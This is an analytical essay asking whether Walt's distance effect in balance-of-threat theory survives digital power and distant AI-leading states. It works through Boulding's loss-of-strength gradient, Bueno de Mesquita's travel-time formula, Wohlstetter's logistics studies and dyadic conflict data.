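# Does Geographic Distance Still Reduce Threat When Power Is Digital?

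## Why did Walt expect nearby states to seem more threatening?

Balance-of-threat theory explains how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed it in a 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, and expanded it in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). The theory holds that governments ally against the state that threatens them most, even if another state is more powerful. Threat depends partly on distance, so a nearby state is more threatening than a distant one, all else being equal. This decline in threat with distance is the distance effect.

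Walt had armies and navies in mind. A government can now break into computers on another continent, and a company can switch off a service that foreign ministries use every day. This raises the question of whether distance still reduces threat when power is exercised over networks. The hardest case is a distant AI leader, meaning a faraway state whose companies build the most capable AI models. At the end of 2026 that state is the United States, with China some months behind.

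### Threat is more than power

Walt was correcting the older balance-of-power theory, which predicts that states will join forces against the strongest state among them. Its best-known modern version is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States balance when they ally or arm against a danger, and bandwagon when they side with the dangerous state in the hope that it will spare them or share its winnings.

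Walt agreed with Waltz that balancing is the normal response and gave two reasons in the 1985 article. A state that joins the dominant power has to trust that power's continued goodwill. It would also have more influence on the weaker side, because its partners there would need it more.

Walt disputed the idea that danger comes from strength alone. The figures in his *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988) show that the great coalitions of the twentieth century fit that idea badly, because each formed against the weaker side. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the share opposing Germany reached 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence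 by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950, the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet most of the world's other substantial powers sided with Washington.

Walt therefore put threat in the place of power, and named four sources of it:

- Aggregate power is a state's total stock of people, industry, technology and soldiers. The United States fought Germany in both world wars, Walt wrote in *American Primacy* (2002), to stop it from dominating Europe, because a Europe under one master could have turned its attention across the Atlantic.
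- Geographic proximity is nearness. Before 1914 German diplomats complained that the British press fussed over Germany's growing navy, and the Foreign Office replied that Brazil's navy attracted less notice because Brazil was far away.
- Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost. The Soviet Union had a large army that suited the conquest of territory, and this alarmed Western Europe more than an equally expensive coastal defence would have done.
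- Perceived aggressive intentions are what other governments believe a state wants. Europe responded sluggishly to Nazi Germany until events removed any doubt about Hitler's aims.

### Why proximity is on the list

Walt expected nearby states to seem more threatening because power projection, the effective use of force or pressure away from one's own territory, weakens with distance. An army has to move, eat and refuel, and all of this gets harder the farther it goes from home. A neighbour can therefore use more of its strength than an equally strong state across an ocean can. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whose work Walt cites on this point, called the rate at which strength declines with distance the loss-of-strength gradient. Four decades later, Walt (2026) made the point more loosely in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, writing that states close by "tend to be more worrisome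 than those that are far away".

Walt's expectation about how threatening states seem rests on a mechanism about what they can do. *Grand Strategy: The Balance of Power*, from the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes distance's effect on how well a state can turn its power into results from its effect on the threats that states perceive from each other. The two usually change together, but people can overestimate or underestimate what a distant state can do to them.

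Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, especially borders, so they can seem more threatening for reasons unrelated to logistics. Walt acknowledges this in a footnote to *The Origins of Alliances*. This part of the distance effect would remain even if states could attack perfectly over any distance through a network, because neighbours would still have border disputes.

### Distant allies and weak neighbours

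If nearby states seem more threatening, distant great powers make attractive allies because they are strong enough to help but too far away to take over. The resulting alliances look like a checkerboard on a map. Walt found this pattern in Kautilya, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft, who considered a neighboring king an enemy and the king on that enemy's far side a friend.

The Cold War is Walt's largest example. The Soviet Union was close to many medium-sized powers in Europe and Asia, and its leaders openly meant to spread communism. Two oceans separated the United States from these countries, and it had no territorial ambitions there. They allied with the United States, the stronger but more distant power. Walt later gave America's geographic isolation as one reason so few states balanced against it after the Soviet collapse.

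The 1988 study tests the theory on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran in 1946 is the most instructive case because its distant ally, the United States, offered so little. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after American and British forces left, and pro-Soviet republics had appeared in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish areas. The Shah had been seeking American support since 1943, when he told American officials that a guarantee would help against the Soviet threat. Through the summer of 1946, he and his prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, repeatedly asked the American ambassador what specific help they could expect. They got cautious advice to rely on the United Nations.

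Qavam at first made an oil agreement with Moscow and, in August, invited three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet, but he dismissed them in October. Washington announced a sale of military equipment eleven days later, and Qavam went ahead with plans to retake Azerbaijan. Walt treats the earlier concessions as tactics and concludes that American credibility had little to do with Iran's wish to balance. Other accounts give more weight to the ambassador's private urging in October. A sceptic could add that Qavam's conduct that summer looked much like the start of bandwagoning, and that it seems tactical only because of the outcome.

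Pakistan faced a larger India next door. *Pakistan-Iran Relations in a Regional Context* recounts that Pakistan sought American support mainly to deter India and only to some extent against the Soviet Union. India drew closer to Moscow.

Walt allows an exception for weak states next to strong ones. A small state adds little to a coalition, so its choice of side barely affects who wins, but a strong neighbour can punish it at once if angered. If the neighbour could overrun it before help arrived, resistance may look pointless. Walt quotes Urho Kekkonen, Finland's long-time president, who said that as a great power's ally Finland would have to guard the Russian border, would be the first country invaded when war came, and would have no say in the decision to fight.

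The Greek historian Thucydides recorded a much older case, which The American Interest's *Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (2017) analyses. In 415 BC Athens sent an expedition to Sicily and asked the small city of Camarina to join it against Syracuse, Camarina's powerful neighbour. The Athenian envoy, Euphemus, reassured the Camarinaeans that the voyage was too long for Athens to hold Sicilian cities in subjection, even if it wanted to. The envoy from Syracuse pointed out that his city would still be next door when the war was over, and that its enmity would last.

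Camarina disliked Syracuse and feared it more than it feared Athens. It appeared to side with neither, but it sent Syracuse a few horsemen and, two years later, a substantial force. Euphemus was right that distance made Athens less dangerous, but it also made Athenian protection less dependable. A theory of alliances has to account for both effects, and the loss of protection can matter more to a weak state.

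Scholars dispute how often states respond to a threat by balancing, or allying against it. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), argued that states often join the stronger side for gain, with fear playing little part, and the historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing is the most common response. If they are right, whom a government fears is a poor guide to whom it will ally against. Distance could then affect fear strongly but alliances only weakly.

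### Four digital channels

Digital power is the ability to harm, spy on or pressure another state through networks, software and computing services. Digital power and the weapons now guided by software give a distant state four ways to reach a country without sending an army.

- Cyber operations are intrusions into another state's computers and networks, to steal information, alter it or stop systems from working. AI models can help at several stages, for instance by finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them.
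- Remote autonomy means weapons or software agents that carry out a task far from their operators without continuous human control. A drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link is an example.
- Cloud dependence is reliance on computing and storage that companies subject to another state's laws run. A ministry that keeps its email with such a company is exposed to orders from a government it did not elect and cannot sue.
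- Model access is permission to use an AI model that runs on its owner's servers, and the owner can withdraw it. A state avoids this exposure if it runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the maker's permission.

Cyber operations and remote autonomy do damage by intrusion or force. Cloud dependence and model access let a supplier harm a country by cutting off service, but only if that country is already a customer. None of the factors on Walt's list quite matches this, since offensive capability, as he uses it, concerns what one state can do to another by attacking.

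### Longer reach or a better weapon?

Even for outright attacks, there is an ambiguity in how to fit a long-range weapon into the theory. Walt never turned his four sources into a formula, and he conceded in the 1988 article that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure. Writing one down still makes the ambiguity easier to see. Let T be the threat that a state poses, P its aggregate power, d its distance, O its offensive capability and I its perceived intentions. Then

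T = f(P, d, O, I), where T falls as d rises.

If the state then acquires a weapon with unlimited range, an analyst can record this either as a change in the role of d, since threat no longer falls as distance rises, or as an increase in O, with the role of d unchanged. Walt's scheme permits both, because proximity matters largely by making attack easier, and offensive capability also measures ease of attack. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which Walt recommends on this subject, treats geography and technology together as the two main factors that decide whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

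If distance (d) no longer affects threat, a distant state and a neighbour with the same power, weapons and intentions are equally threatening. If offensive power (O) has increased instead, the distant state is more threatening than it used to be, but still less threatening than a neighbour with the same weapons. A major attack from 8,000 kilometres away is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires comparing states with similar weapons at different distances to see whether the difference in threat between near and far states has disappeared.

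The two readings also lead to different forecasts about alliances. Walt expected in *The Origins of Alliances* that when attack looks easy, great powers would balance more vigorously and weak states would bandwagon more often, leaving few neutrals. A rise in O could therefore push some governments towards the AI leader and others away from it.

### Three meanings of "distance no longer matters"

The phrase can stand for three separate claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of all three.

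The capacity claim is that distance no longer limits a state's capacity to harm. Testing it requires technical and operational evidence about how much time, staff and equipment attacks take at short and long range, how much damage they do and how long the damage lasts. An attack across an ocean establishes the claim only if it does about as much harm, for about as much effort, as the same attacker could do to a neighboring state.

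The perception claim is that distance no longer shapes whom people fear. Opinion surveys and governments' threat assessments can help test this, especially where they make it possible to compare near and far states of similar power and conduct. How threatening a state seems can differ widely from its capacity to do harm. In 1950, the United States had a stronger navy and air force than the Soviet Union and a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons, but Western Europeans were afraid of the Soviet Union.

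The alignment claim is that distance no longer shapes whom states align against. The evidence for or against it is in the treaties governments sign, the bases they grant, the weapons they buy and the foreign suppliers they drop. The case of Camarina shows the risk of inferring alignment from fear.

Statistics on armed conflict do not correspond neatly to any one of these claims. Their unit is usually the dyad, a pair of states. *IP Equations*, part of the documentation for the International Futures forecasting model, also uses dyads and defines threat as the probability that one state will challenge another militarily, estimated partly from a database of militarised disputes. Such figures record behaviour, so if neighbours clash more often, the count alone cannot show whether this is because they can reach each other or because they have more to fight about.

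Intentions also make the evidence on alignment harder to interpret. Walt argued in January 2026 that America's friends were starting to distance themselves from it, and pointed to President Trump's territorial designs on Canada and Greenland, tariff threats and use of force. Their geographic distance from the United States had not changed since 1950. A European government that moves its data off American servers may be reacting to Washington's conduct, and would have worried less about the same servers under a president it trusted.

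## How quickly does power decline with distance?

Walt put proximity on his list because power projection weakens with distance, but he gave no figure for how fast. Kenneth Boulding, who coined the term loss-of-strength gradient, had already proposed a model of the decline in his book *Conflict and Defense* (1962). Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes Boulding's summary of it, "the further, the weaker". Analysts can use the model to work out what would have to change before a distant state could do as much harm as a neighbour.

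### Boulding's two-state model

Boulding imagined a world of two countries on a single line. Each country is strongest at home, and its strength falls steadily as its forces move towards the other. He drew this as a diagram, but the algebra is short. Put state A at point 0 and state B at distance D. At home A has strength A₀, and it loses *a* units for every kilometre its forces travel. B starts with B₀ and loses *b* units per kilometre. At any point x between them:

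A's strength = A₀ − a·x

B's strength = B₀ − b(D − x)

The two are equally strong where these expressions are equal, which is at

x = (A₀ − B₀ + bD) / (a + b).

On A's side of this point A is stronger, and Boulding called that area A's sphere of influence. B is safe at home if A's forces would arrive weaker than B's:

A₀ − aD < B₀.

Boulding calls a country that passes this test against every rival "unconditionally viable". A country that fails it survives only because a stronger state leaves it alone or someone else deters an attack.

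Suppose country A has a strength of 100 and country B has 40, and both lose 1 unit for every 100 km from home. If they are 8,000 km apart, A's forces would reach B with a strength of 20, below B's 40 at home, so B is safe. The two are equally strong 7,000 km from A, where both have 30. If they are only 500 km apart, A's forces would arrive with 95, and A is stronger everywhere between them. B is safe only if A is more than 6,000 km away.

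Whether two countries are evenly matched therefore depends on where they confront each other. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to military disputes, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that they have neglected the loss-of-strength gradient.

A state can also change its gradient, most obviously by building bases abroad. Suppose A moves 30 of its 100 units to a base 1,000 km from B, and each unit loses 1 per cent of its value for every 100 km it travels. The 30 units arrive as 27, and the 70 still at home, which must travel the full 8,000 km, arrive as 14. A can now bring 41 units against B's 40 without adding any to its total. The base has flattened A's gradient, cutting its average loss over the whole distance from 1 unit per 100 km to about 0.74. Without a base, A would need 205 units at home to get the same result.

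Boulding used this reasoning in the Cold War debate about arms. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) reports that he thought it made more sense for the United States to keep forces in Europe than to add to its total strength, especially its nuclear strength, though he attached many disclaimers to this conclusion. A country can threaten a rival this way only if some country near the rival is willing to host its soldiers, and the host probably fears the rival more than it fears the country sending them.

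Demarest and colleagues also read Boulding's diagram as showing that B could push the point of equal strength back towards A even while A's total strength was growing faster than B's. Under the formula, this can't happen if both slopes stay the same, because *x* then rises whenever A gains more strength than B. B could do it by getting better at moving its forces, which lowers *b*.

### What the model leaves out

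In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) objected that Boulding's model has no uncertainty. Both sides know exactly how strong they will be at every point, so neither has any reason to gamble as Germany did in 1914, when it tried to beat France quickly. Schelling also cited the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz, who warned that an army that advances too far may be thrown back a long way, whereas in Boulding's model it would stop at the point of equal strength.

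Another problem is that the model has only two countries. Schelling doubted that such a model could explain how the Americans won independence from Britain, which they did with French help. This matters for balance-of-threat theory because a theory of alliances needs at least three states.

Boulding also left out how much loss the attacker is willing to accept. Schelling's example is a battle of 1444 in which a Swiss force, outnumbered fifteen to one, attacked an invading French army and killed twice its own number before it was wiped out. The French prince leading the invasion had won, but he decided that going further would bring too many losses and took his army home. The rest of Switzerland was spared even though the Swiss weren't safe by Boulding's test, since the invader was stronger than they were on their own ground.

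So the condition A₀ − aD < B₀ is better read as a test of whether A can overrun B than of whether A will attack. A may be strong enough to win and still not attack, or it may attack because it has misjudged its strength.

### How to measure distance

Kilometres are a poor guide to how hard a country is to reach. Schelling pointed out that if distance is measured in transport costs, there is no need for a separate gradient, because a country that costs twice as much to reach counts as twice as far away. A technology that halves the cost of reaching a country therefore halves its distance.

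Diplomatic quarrels can make military routes longer and more expensive. Demarest and colleagues give the example of 1986, when France closed its airspace to American aircraft flying from Britain to bomb Libya, and they had to take a long detour. They also report an estimate, from a conversation in their office, that lunch for one American soldier in Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan, might cost about 130 dollars by the time it arrived. That is an anecdote, but it illustrates the kind of expense that makes power decline with distance.

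There is no strong reason to expect power to decline in a straight line either. The American diplomat George Kennan wrote that a country's power becomes less effective "in proportion to the distance involved". In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that the relation had never been so simple, since supplies generally move more cheaply and easily by water than over land. A port across an ocean can therefore be easier to reach than a nearby valley behind mountains.

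Even the distance in kilometres between two states depends on which points are measured. Pickering calculated ten different distances for every pair of states from 1946 to 2010, including the shortest distance between their borders, the distance between their capitals, and the distance from each capital to the other country's border. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, so measuring between capitals makes the Mexican-American War of 1846 look like a long-range conflict, although the two countries share a long border. Counting overseas possessions can make states look too close instead, since France would then border Brazil through French Guiana.

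Two states may have to project power over different distances to attack each other. During the Iran-Iraq war, each side gathered weapons at the part of the border closest to the other's capital, and Tehran and Baghdad are not equally far from that border. Lemke (1995), in *The tyranny of distance*, still used the distance between capitals, which treats attack as equally hard in both directions. He mainly wanted to identify which pairs of states could plausibly go to war, and he argued that these include some distant pairs but not all neighbours.

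Pickering then compared his distances with records of war from 1946 to 2001. The data cover 553,274 cases, each a pair of states in one year, and only 294 involved war. He found that each type of distance could be significantly related to conflict. The link between nearness and war therefore doesn't depend on choosing one particular measure of distance, though it could come from neighbours' quarrels as much as from their ability to reach each other.

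### Bueno de Mesquita's formula

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed a curve based on travel time in *The War Trap* (1981). The book's theory is that leaders start wars only when they expect to gain more than they lose. To apply it, he needed an estimate of how strong each state would be at the place where it had to fight. He took a state's share of the total capabilities of all states, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusted it for distance:

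adjusted share = (share)^k, where k = log₁₀[(miles ÷ miles per day) + 10 − e].

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Dividing miles by miles per day gives the journey time in days. A longer journey makes the exponent k larger, and raising a number below 1 to a larger power gives a smaller result.

Suppose a state has a share of 0.20 and its forces travel 500 miles a day. They can reach a target 500 miles away in one day, so k is log₁₀(8.28), or about 0.92, and the adjusted share is about 0.23. A target 5,000 miles away takes ten days to reach, so k is about 1.24 and the adjusted share is about 0.14. The state is about 40 per cent weaker at the farther target than at the nearer one.

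The loss is proportionally smaller for strong states. With the same travel speed, the formula gives these results:

| Share of all states' capabilities | Adjusted share at 500 miles | Adjusted share at 5,000 miles | Loss between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 62% |
| 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.136 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.529 | 0.424 | 20% |

This fits the common observation that great powers can fight far from home and small states mostly can't. In Boulding's straight-line model, a strong state also reaches farther, but only because it starts with more power.

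If the speed rises to 50,000 miles a day, the state with a share of 0.20 has an adjusted share of 0.249 at 500 miles and 0.247 at 5,000 miles. As the speed approaches infinity, the journey time approaches zero and both figures approach 0.25, so distance no longer makes any difference. The gap between strong and weak states remains, however, so a state with a small share would still be weak everywhere.

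The adjusted share is higher than the 0.20 the state started with whenever the journey takes less than *e* days, or about 1,360 miles at 500 miles a day. Adjusted shares are useful for comparing one state's strength at different distances, but they don't measure how many soldiers or weapons arrive.

The formula also includes no obstacle except travel time. Malicious code can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second, so the formula would treat every country as very close in cyber operations, which would be accurate only if delivery were the slow part of an attack.

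There is some evidence that states respond to the cost of projecting power. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013) examined militarised disputes between 1870 and 2000, along with trends over time from 1870 to 1936. States projected power more often and farther from home as doing so became cheaper, or as they became rich enough to afford it. This suggests that a flatter gradient changes what governments do as well as what they could do, though it doesn't follow that they start to treat near and far countries alike.

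### When part of a state's power is digital

Neither model was designed for a mix of power that has to travel and power that hardly has to. An example with invented numbers shows how this mix changes the effect of distance.

In the earlier example, a state with a strength of 100 delivers 95 per cent of its physical power at 500 km and 20 per cent at 8,000 km, and the defender has a strength of 40. If a quarter of the attacker's power is digital and loses nothing with distance, the attacker delivers about 96 against the neighbour (95 per cent of 75, plus 25) and 40 against the distant country (20 per cent of 75, plus 25).

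If *s* is the digital share of the attacker's power, the gap between what it can deliver near and far is

(95 + 5s) − (20 + 80s) = 75(1 − s).

| Digital share of power | Delivered at 500 km | Delivered at 8,000 km | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| A quarter | 96 | 40 | 56 |
| A half | 98 | 60 | 38 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An attacker is as dangerous to distant countries as to nearby ones only when all of its power is digital. A state with any army that poses a threat is more dangerous to its neighbours than to countries across an ocean. This is the main reason to doubt the strong form of the capacity claim, that distance no longer limits the capacity to harm.

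Yet the distant country's position has changed a lot. The attacker arrives with half the defender's strength when none of its power is digital, but matches the defender when a quarter is, and any larger digital share puts it ahead. The distance at which the defender is safe has grown from 6,000 to 8,000 km. A distant country can therefore lose its protection while three-quarters of the distance effect remains. By the same figures, a distant state can now be dangerous and still be less dangerous than a neighbour.

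This exercise is weak because it adds up different kinds of harm as if they had a common unit. Twenty-five units of digital power might mean blacked-out cities or stolen files, neither of which is equivalent to occupying territory. The defender's 40 units are just as doubtful. If they consist of tanks, they don't help against an intrusion into the power grid, and the defender might be exposed to digital attack however large its army is. Boulding had a similar problem with physical force alone. In 1962 he thought that measuring a state's strength would be difficult but possible. By 1989, Pickering notes, he had decided that constructing a variable for power was "virtually impossible".

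The result also depends on the assumption that digital power works on its own. Suppose instead that it mainly helps soldiers, for example by blinding the enemy's radar before an air raid, and that it makes whatever force arrives 25 per cent more effective. The same attacker with 100 units of physical power then delivers about 119 near home and 25 far away. The gap grows from 75 to 94, but the attacker still delivers 4.75 times as much near home as far away, so it is more dangerous everywhere while distance reduces its power by the same proportion as before. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether digital attacks do serious damage on their own or mostly when an army is there to take advantage of them.

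### Weaker interests and poorer information

A government loses strength with distance, and it may also care less about faraway places and know less about them. These last two declines are called the loss-of-interest gradient and the loss-of-information gradient. In *Distance, Interests or Information?*, a lecture on military performance from ancient Rome to the present, the political scientist Erik Gartzke offered them as alternatives to distance itself.

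Under the loss-of-interest gradient, a distant state is less threatening because it has less reason to attack. A civil war next door can send refugees and gunmen across the border, whereas the same war on another continent may have little direct effect. Pickering quotes the linguist George Zipf as saying that a boil on one's own neck is more worrying than a famine in China. A government that cares less will also accept fewer losses, so even a strong state may give up early in a distant war.

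Suppose that the threat an attacker poses is the strength it can deliver multiplied by the chance that it has a reason to use it. Suppose also that all of its power is digital, so it can deliver 100 units anywhere. If it is twice as likely to quarrel with its neighbour as with a country 8,000 km away, it is still twice as threatening to the neighbour. Perfect reach would remove the effect of distance on the strength it can deliver, but not on the chance of a quarrel.

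A state's interests don't depend very closely on distance, though. Wohlstetter observed that English people and North Americans often understand Australians better than their immediate neighbours. Centuries of sea travel had given Britain, Spain, France, Portugal and the Netherlands lasting ties to some of the most remote places on earth. He expected cheaper transport and communications to spread interests farther. If he was right, a technology that extends a state's reach may also give it more reasons to use that reach, because its companies and citizens will have more at stake abroad.

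The loss-of-information gradient is the decline in a government's knowledge of other countries as distance grows. To use force well, a government needs to know where the important targets are, who runs them and how the other side is likely to react. It usually knows these things better about a country whose language its officials speak and whose territory they can visit easily. Boulding argued that long-range weapons have the same problem, because the farther a projectile flies, the harder it is to know whether it has hit its target, and so the harder it is to aim the next one.

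Schelling thought Boulding overstated the importance of distance. Armies could lose track of a battle even before missiles existed. During the Battle of the Marne in 1914, German headquarters lost almost all contact with its own armies, and a lieutenant colonel it had sent to the front to find out what was happening gave the order to retreat.

Poor information can also make a distant state more dangerous. A government that knows little about a faraway country may underestimate its defences or misread its intentions, and start a fight that a better-informed government would have avoided. So the information gradient makes it harder for a state to use force precisely, but it could either raise or lower the risk of war. Digital spying can partly flatten the gradient, since officials can read a foreign ministry's email without leaving home, although interpreting the email is harder than reading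 it.

### Why neighbours have more to fight over

Pickering describes two comparisons that scholars have used to explain why neighbouring states fight more. Boxers can't fight unless they are within reach of each other, and people quarrel more with the family next door than with a family several houses away. The political scientist Harvey Starr similarly distinguished between opportunity (whether two states can physically get at each other) and willingness (whether they want to).

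Neighbours quarrel over borders, but they also deal with each other more than distant countries do. They share rivers and fishing grounds, their citizens cross back and forth, and each has minorities or exiles living in the other. These dealings give them more chances to quarrel and to cooperate. The economist Solomon Polachek found that nearness increased both conflict and cooperation, and that the effect was stronger among countries that didn't trade with each other. He also found that trade reduced conflict most between countries that were close together.

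Polachek's result suggests that distance matters for more than military reach. Trade doesn't move a neighbour's tanks farther from the border, so if it still makes conflict less likely, the danger neighbours pose must depend partly on how they get along.

### Combining power, proximity and interests

Markowitz and Fariss (2018), in *Power, proximity, and democracy*, combined several of these factors into one measure of how competitive each country's environment was in each year. They wanted to explain why only some powerful states build forces that can fight far from home, and they argued that states do so when their environment is competitive.

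The measure of potential threat depends on how close a country is to every other state, how large those states' economies are relative to its own, and how compatible their interests are with its own. Economic power represents what another state could afford to do, proximity how easily it could do it, and incompatible interests whether it might want to. These factors are close to Walt's, but economic power replaces offensive weapons, and the other state's interests replace its perceived intentions.

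A simplified formula, which isn't their equation, shows how the ingredients might work together:

potential threat to a country = the sum, over all other states, of relative economic power × closeness × incompatibility of interests.

If the three factors multiply like this, a state with fully compatible interests adds nothing to the total, however rich or close it is. A hostile state adds little if it is poor or far away. Digital power would make distant states effectively closer, which would raise the scores of large, hostile economies on other continents the most. The threat a country faces from an AI leader would therefore depend less on distance and more on how compatible their interests are.

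To test their measure, Markowitz and Fariss used the total tonnage of each country's naval ships as an indicator of its ability to project power. States in more competitive environments tended to invest more in such forces. They argued that this helped explain why, for the previous quarter of a century, several states had large economies but only one had overwhelming military reach. A rich country has less need of an ocean-going navy when its interests are compatible with those of other rich countries. Markowitz and Fariss expected this to change as rising powers with incompatible interests spent more on projecting force.

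These results support the idea that governments respond to a combination of power, nearness and conflicting interests. They are weaker evidence about distance alone, because the measure combines all three and could fit well even if distance contributed little. Naval tonnage is also an imperfect indicator of fear, because a government afraid of the army across its land border would do better to buy tanks and artillery, which tonnage doesn't include.

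## Did aircraft and missiles already make distance irrelevant?

In the 1950s and 1960s, several scholars concluded that long-range bombers and missiles had ended the protection of distance. People now make a similar argument about digital technology. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, for example, suggests that AI and drones may shift power away from whoever holds territory. The older argument is easier to judge because it can be compared with about seventy years of wars and alliances.

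### The case that distance was finished

The fear of attack from the sky is older than the aeroplane. After watching a balloon rise over Paris in 1783, Benjamin Franklin wondered in a letter what prince could afford enough troops to guard against ten thousand men coming down from the clouds. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, quoted the letter in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), where he argued that technology had finally undermined the state's ability to protect its people.

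Herz thought a state was sovereign if it could control its territory and keep foreign armies out, an idea he took from the philosopher Leibniz. He called the state's defensive barrier its "hard shell". Gunpowder had helped create such states by ruining the older system of knights and castles, and Herz thought new weapons might now ruin the territorial state in turn. Stirk explains in a study of Herz's thought that economic blockades, propaganda and air raids had already cracked the shell, because they could reach people behind the front line before the army protecting them was defeated. Nuclear weapons bypassed the shell altogether, and by 1959 Herz had concluded that insecurity was everywhere.

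Boulding reached a similar conclusion about his own gradient. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964) he described a military revolution with two parts: moving armed forces had become much cheaper, and projectiles could fly much farther. In his two-country model, both changes reduce *a*, the strength that country A loses with each kilometre. If *a* falls to zero, distance drops out of the test for B's safety, A₀ − aD < B₀, which becomes

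A₀ < B₀.

Only the stronger of any two countries can then be safe, so at most one country can be safe from all the others. Even that country isn't safe from nuclear missiles, because the armies and ships that make up B₀ can't stop them. Boulding (1986) wrote in *The Economics And The Noneconomics Of The World War Industry* that such weapons had made national defence "essentially obsolete".

Herz and Boulding both concluded that a country has lost its protection because an enemy can hit it. That inference is doubtful, since a country that can't block an attack may still be safe if the attacker would gain nothing from it or if the country could hit back.

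### What it costs to fight far away

Wohlstetter, who had studied bomber bases for the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, disagreed with Boulding, but he also rejected the traditional view that power fades steadily with distance. He thought distance mattered much less in conventional war than people supposed. He and his colleagues had calculated how many tons of supplies each side could deliver to places where the United States might have to fight. On the border between Thailand and Laos, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450 miles. In parts of Iran, it could match the neighbouring Soviet Union. Another 2,000 miles of shipping would have added less than 0.3 per cent to the annual cost of the Korean War.

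These results are possible because ships can carry far more than the ports and roads near the fighting can handle. For a war in the Himalayas, the United States might have shipped 200,000 tons a day to Calcutta, but the mountain routes could have carried only a tiny fraction of that to the front. China would have faced bottlenecks too. The side with better routes near the battlefield has the advantage, even if it came from farther away.

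Wohlstetter's figures measure how much each side could carry, and they would be much worse for the United States if an enemy could sink its ships. They also describe an exceptionally rich country. He was arguing against Americans who wanted to give up distant commitments because of the Vietnam War. He conceded that the United States might fight revolutionary wars badly almost anywhere, and it did not win in Vietnam even though it could get supplies there cheaply.

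He answered Boulding's claim about nuclear weapons in a companion paper, RAND's *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*. If one ignored what the enemy might do, the cost of a strike by 1950s bombers rose faster than the distance to the target. Enemy attacks reversed this result because bases near the Soviet Union were easy to destroy. It was cheaper to keep the bombers in the United States and refuel them on the ground along the way. For the same ability to strike back against a moderate Soviet attack, advanced overseas bases cost about 50 per cent more than this arrangement, refuelling entirely in the air cost about twice as much, and bases at intermediate distances cost nearly three times as much. Distance still affected how much strength a given budget could buy, but here it favoured the side that stayed far away.

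A weapon's range is also a poor measure of the power it gives its owner. Wohlstetter's example was France's first nuclear force, 62 bombers at about ten bases. He estimated that the Soviet Union could almost certainly destroy the whole force on the ground in a surprise attack with about 20 early missiles. A small country with long-range weapons could therefore remain much weaker than a large one at any distance.

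Wohlstetter accepted part of the argument he was criticising. He wrote that better transport and weapons would greatly extend the range at which adversaries could do harm, and that governments would have to worry about places farther away than before. But he did not treat distant states and neighbours as equally dangerous.

### Who has fought whom since 1816

If long-range weapons had made distance irrelevant to war, neighbours would no longer be more likely than distant states to fight each other. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 on seven characteristics that might make war more likely, including equal power, lack of democracy and heavy militarisation. The most important was contiguity, which means sharing a border or lying close together across water. But only the last twenty years of the data fall after 1945, so the finding mostly applies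 to the world before missiles.

*Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict* (Reed and Chiba, 2010) uses data from 1885 to 2000 and counts states as neighbours if they shared a land or river border or had less than 400 miles of water between them. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of disputes, calculated by multiplying the paper's figures.

| | Cases (one pair of states in one year) | Chance of a new militarised dispute | Approximate number of disputes |
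|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 20,466 | 6.3% | 1,290 |
| Other pairs | 444,487 | 0.16% | 710 |

Neighbouring states were about 39 times as likely as other pairs of states to start a dispute in a given year. They made up just over 4 per cent of the cases but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disputes.

These figures combine the periods before and after 1945. For a comparison over time, Reed and Chiba cite the political scientist Paul Hensel, who found that two-thirds of full-scale wars since 1816, and nearly all of those since 1945, began between neighbours. The share before 1945 must therefore have been below two-thirds, so wars became more local in the age of missiles.

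That is the opposite of what one would expect if distance had stopped mattering, but it doesn't show that distance had become a greater obstacle. The great powers, the states most able to fight far from home, may have avoided fighting each other because they had nuclear weapons. Decolonisation also created dozens of new states that could hardly fight anyone except a neighbour. Hensel's count is based on how wars began, so it leaves out distant states that joined later, as the United States did in Korea.

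Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006), in *The Death of Distance*, asked whether globalisation had weakened the link between distance and conflict. They found that distance still influenced both disputes and wars, and that it affected the states most open to the world economy just as much as the others. They also rejected the idea that a "virtual world" would end the relationship. Their evidence on that point is weak, because few serious cyber operations had taken place by 2006.

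Part of the explanation is that neighbours fight over land. *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* compared disputes over territory with disputes over a state's policies or form of government, accounting for whether they occurred before or after the Second World War. Territorial disputes were more likely to become wars, while policy disputes led to war less often than chance would predict.

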